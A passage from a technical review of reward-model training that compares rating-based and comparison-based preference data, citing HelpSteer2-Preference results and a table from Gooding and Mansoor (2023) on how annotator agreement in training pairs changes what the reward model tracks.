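None of these experiments shows whether training on ratings of single answers makes a reward model weight length, accuracy or style more heavily than training on comparisons does. Bansal and colleagues report how often the answers each reward model picked won, but not how long or accurate those answers were. The training data give little reason to expect a difference in length, since the answers GPT-3.5 chose averaged 49.0 words and those it rejected averaged 50.2. A difference in accuracy is more likely, because impressive wrong answers mislead GPT-3.5 more easily when it compares answers than when it scores them singly, and a reward model could inherit that weakness.

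In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, reward models trained on comparisons with the ordinary loss did better on reasoning than those trained on ratings, but worse on safety and difficult chat questions. The scaled loss made all three gaps much smaller, so they probably reflect how the researchers used the comparisons more than the format itself. Training a chatbot with the combined reward model made its answers 27% longer, from about 1,730 characters to 2,200. The reward model had learned from both formats, so the increase can't be attributed to either one.

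The choice of pairs can change what a reward model favours even when the format stays the same. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained reward models on different sets of 2,000 compared summaries. One set had the highest agreement between annotators, one had the lowest, and one had a representative mix. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's scores and experts' ratings of other summaries:

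| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The model trained on high-agreement pairs followed factual consistency most closely, while the one trained on mixed pairs put more weight on relevance and coherence. The model trained on mixed pairs was also the most accurate on unseen comparisons, so choosing pairs to maximise agreement can make a dataset look more reliable while teaching the reward model less. Researchers who train one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons of different answers could easily mistake the effect of answer selection for an effect of the format.
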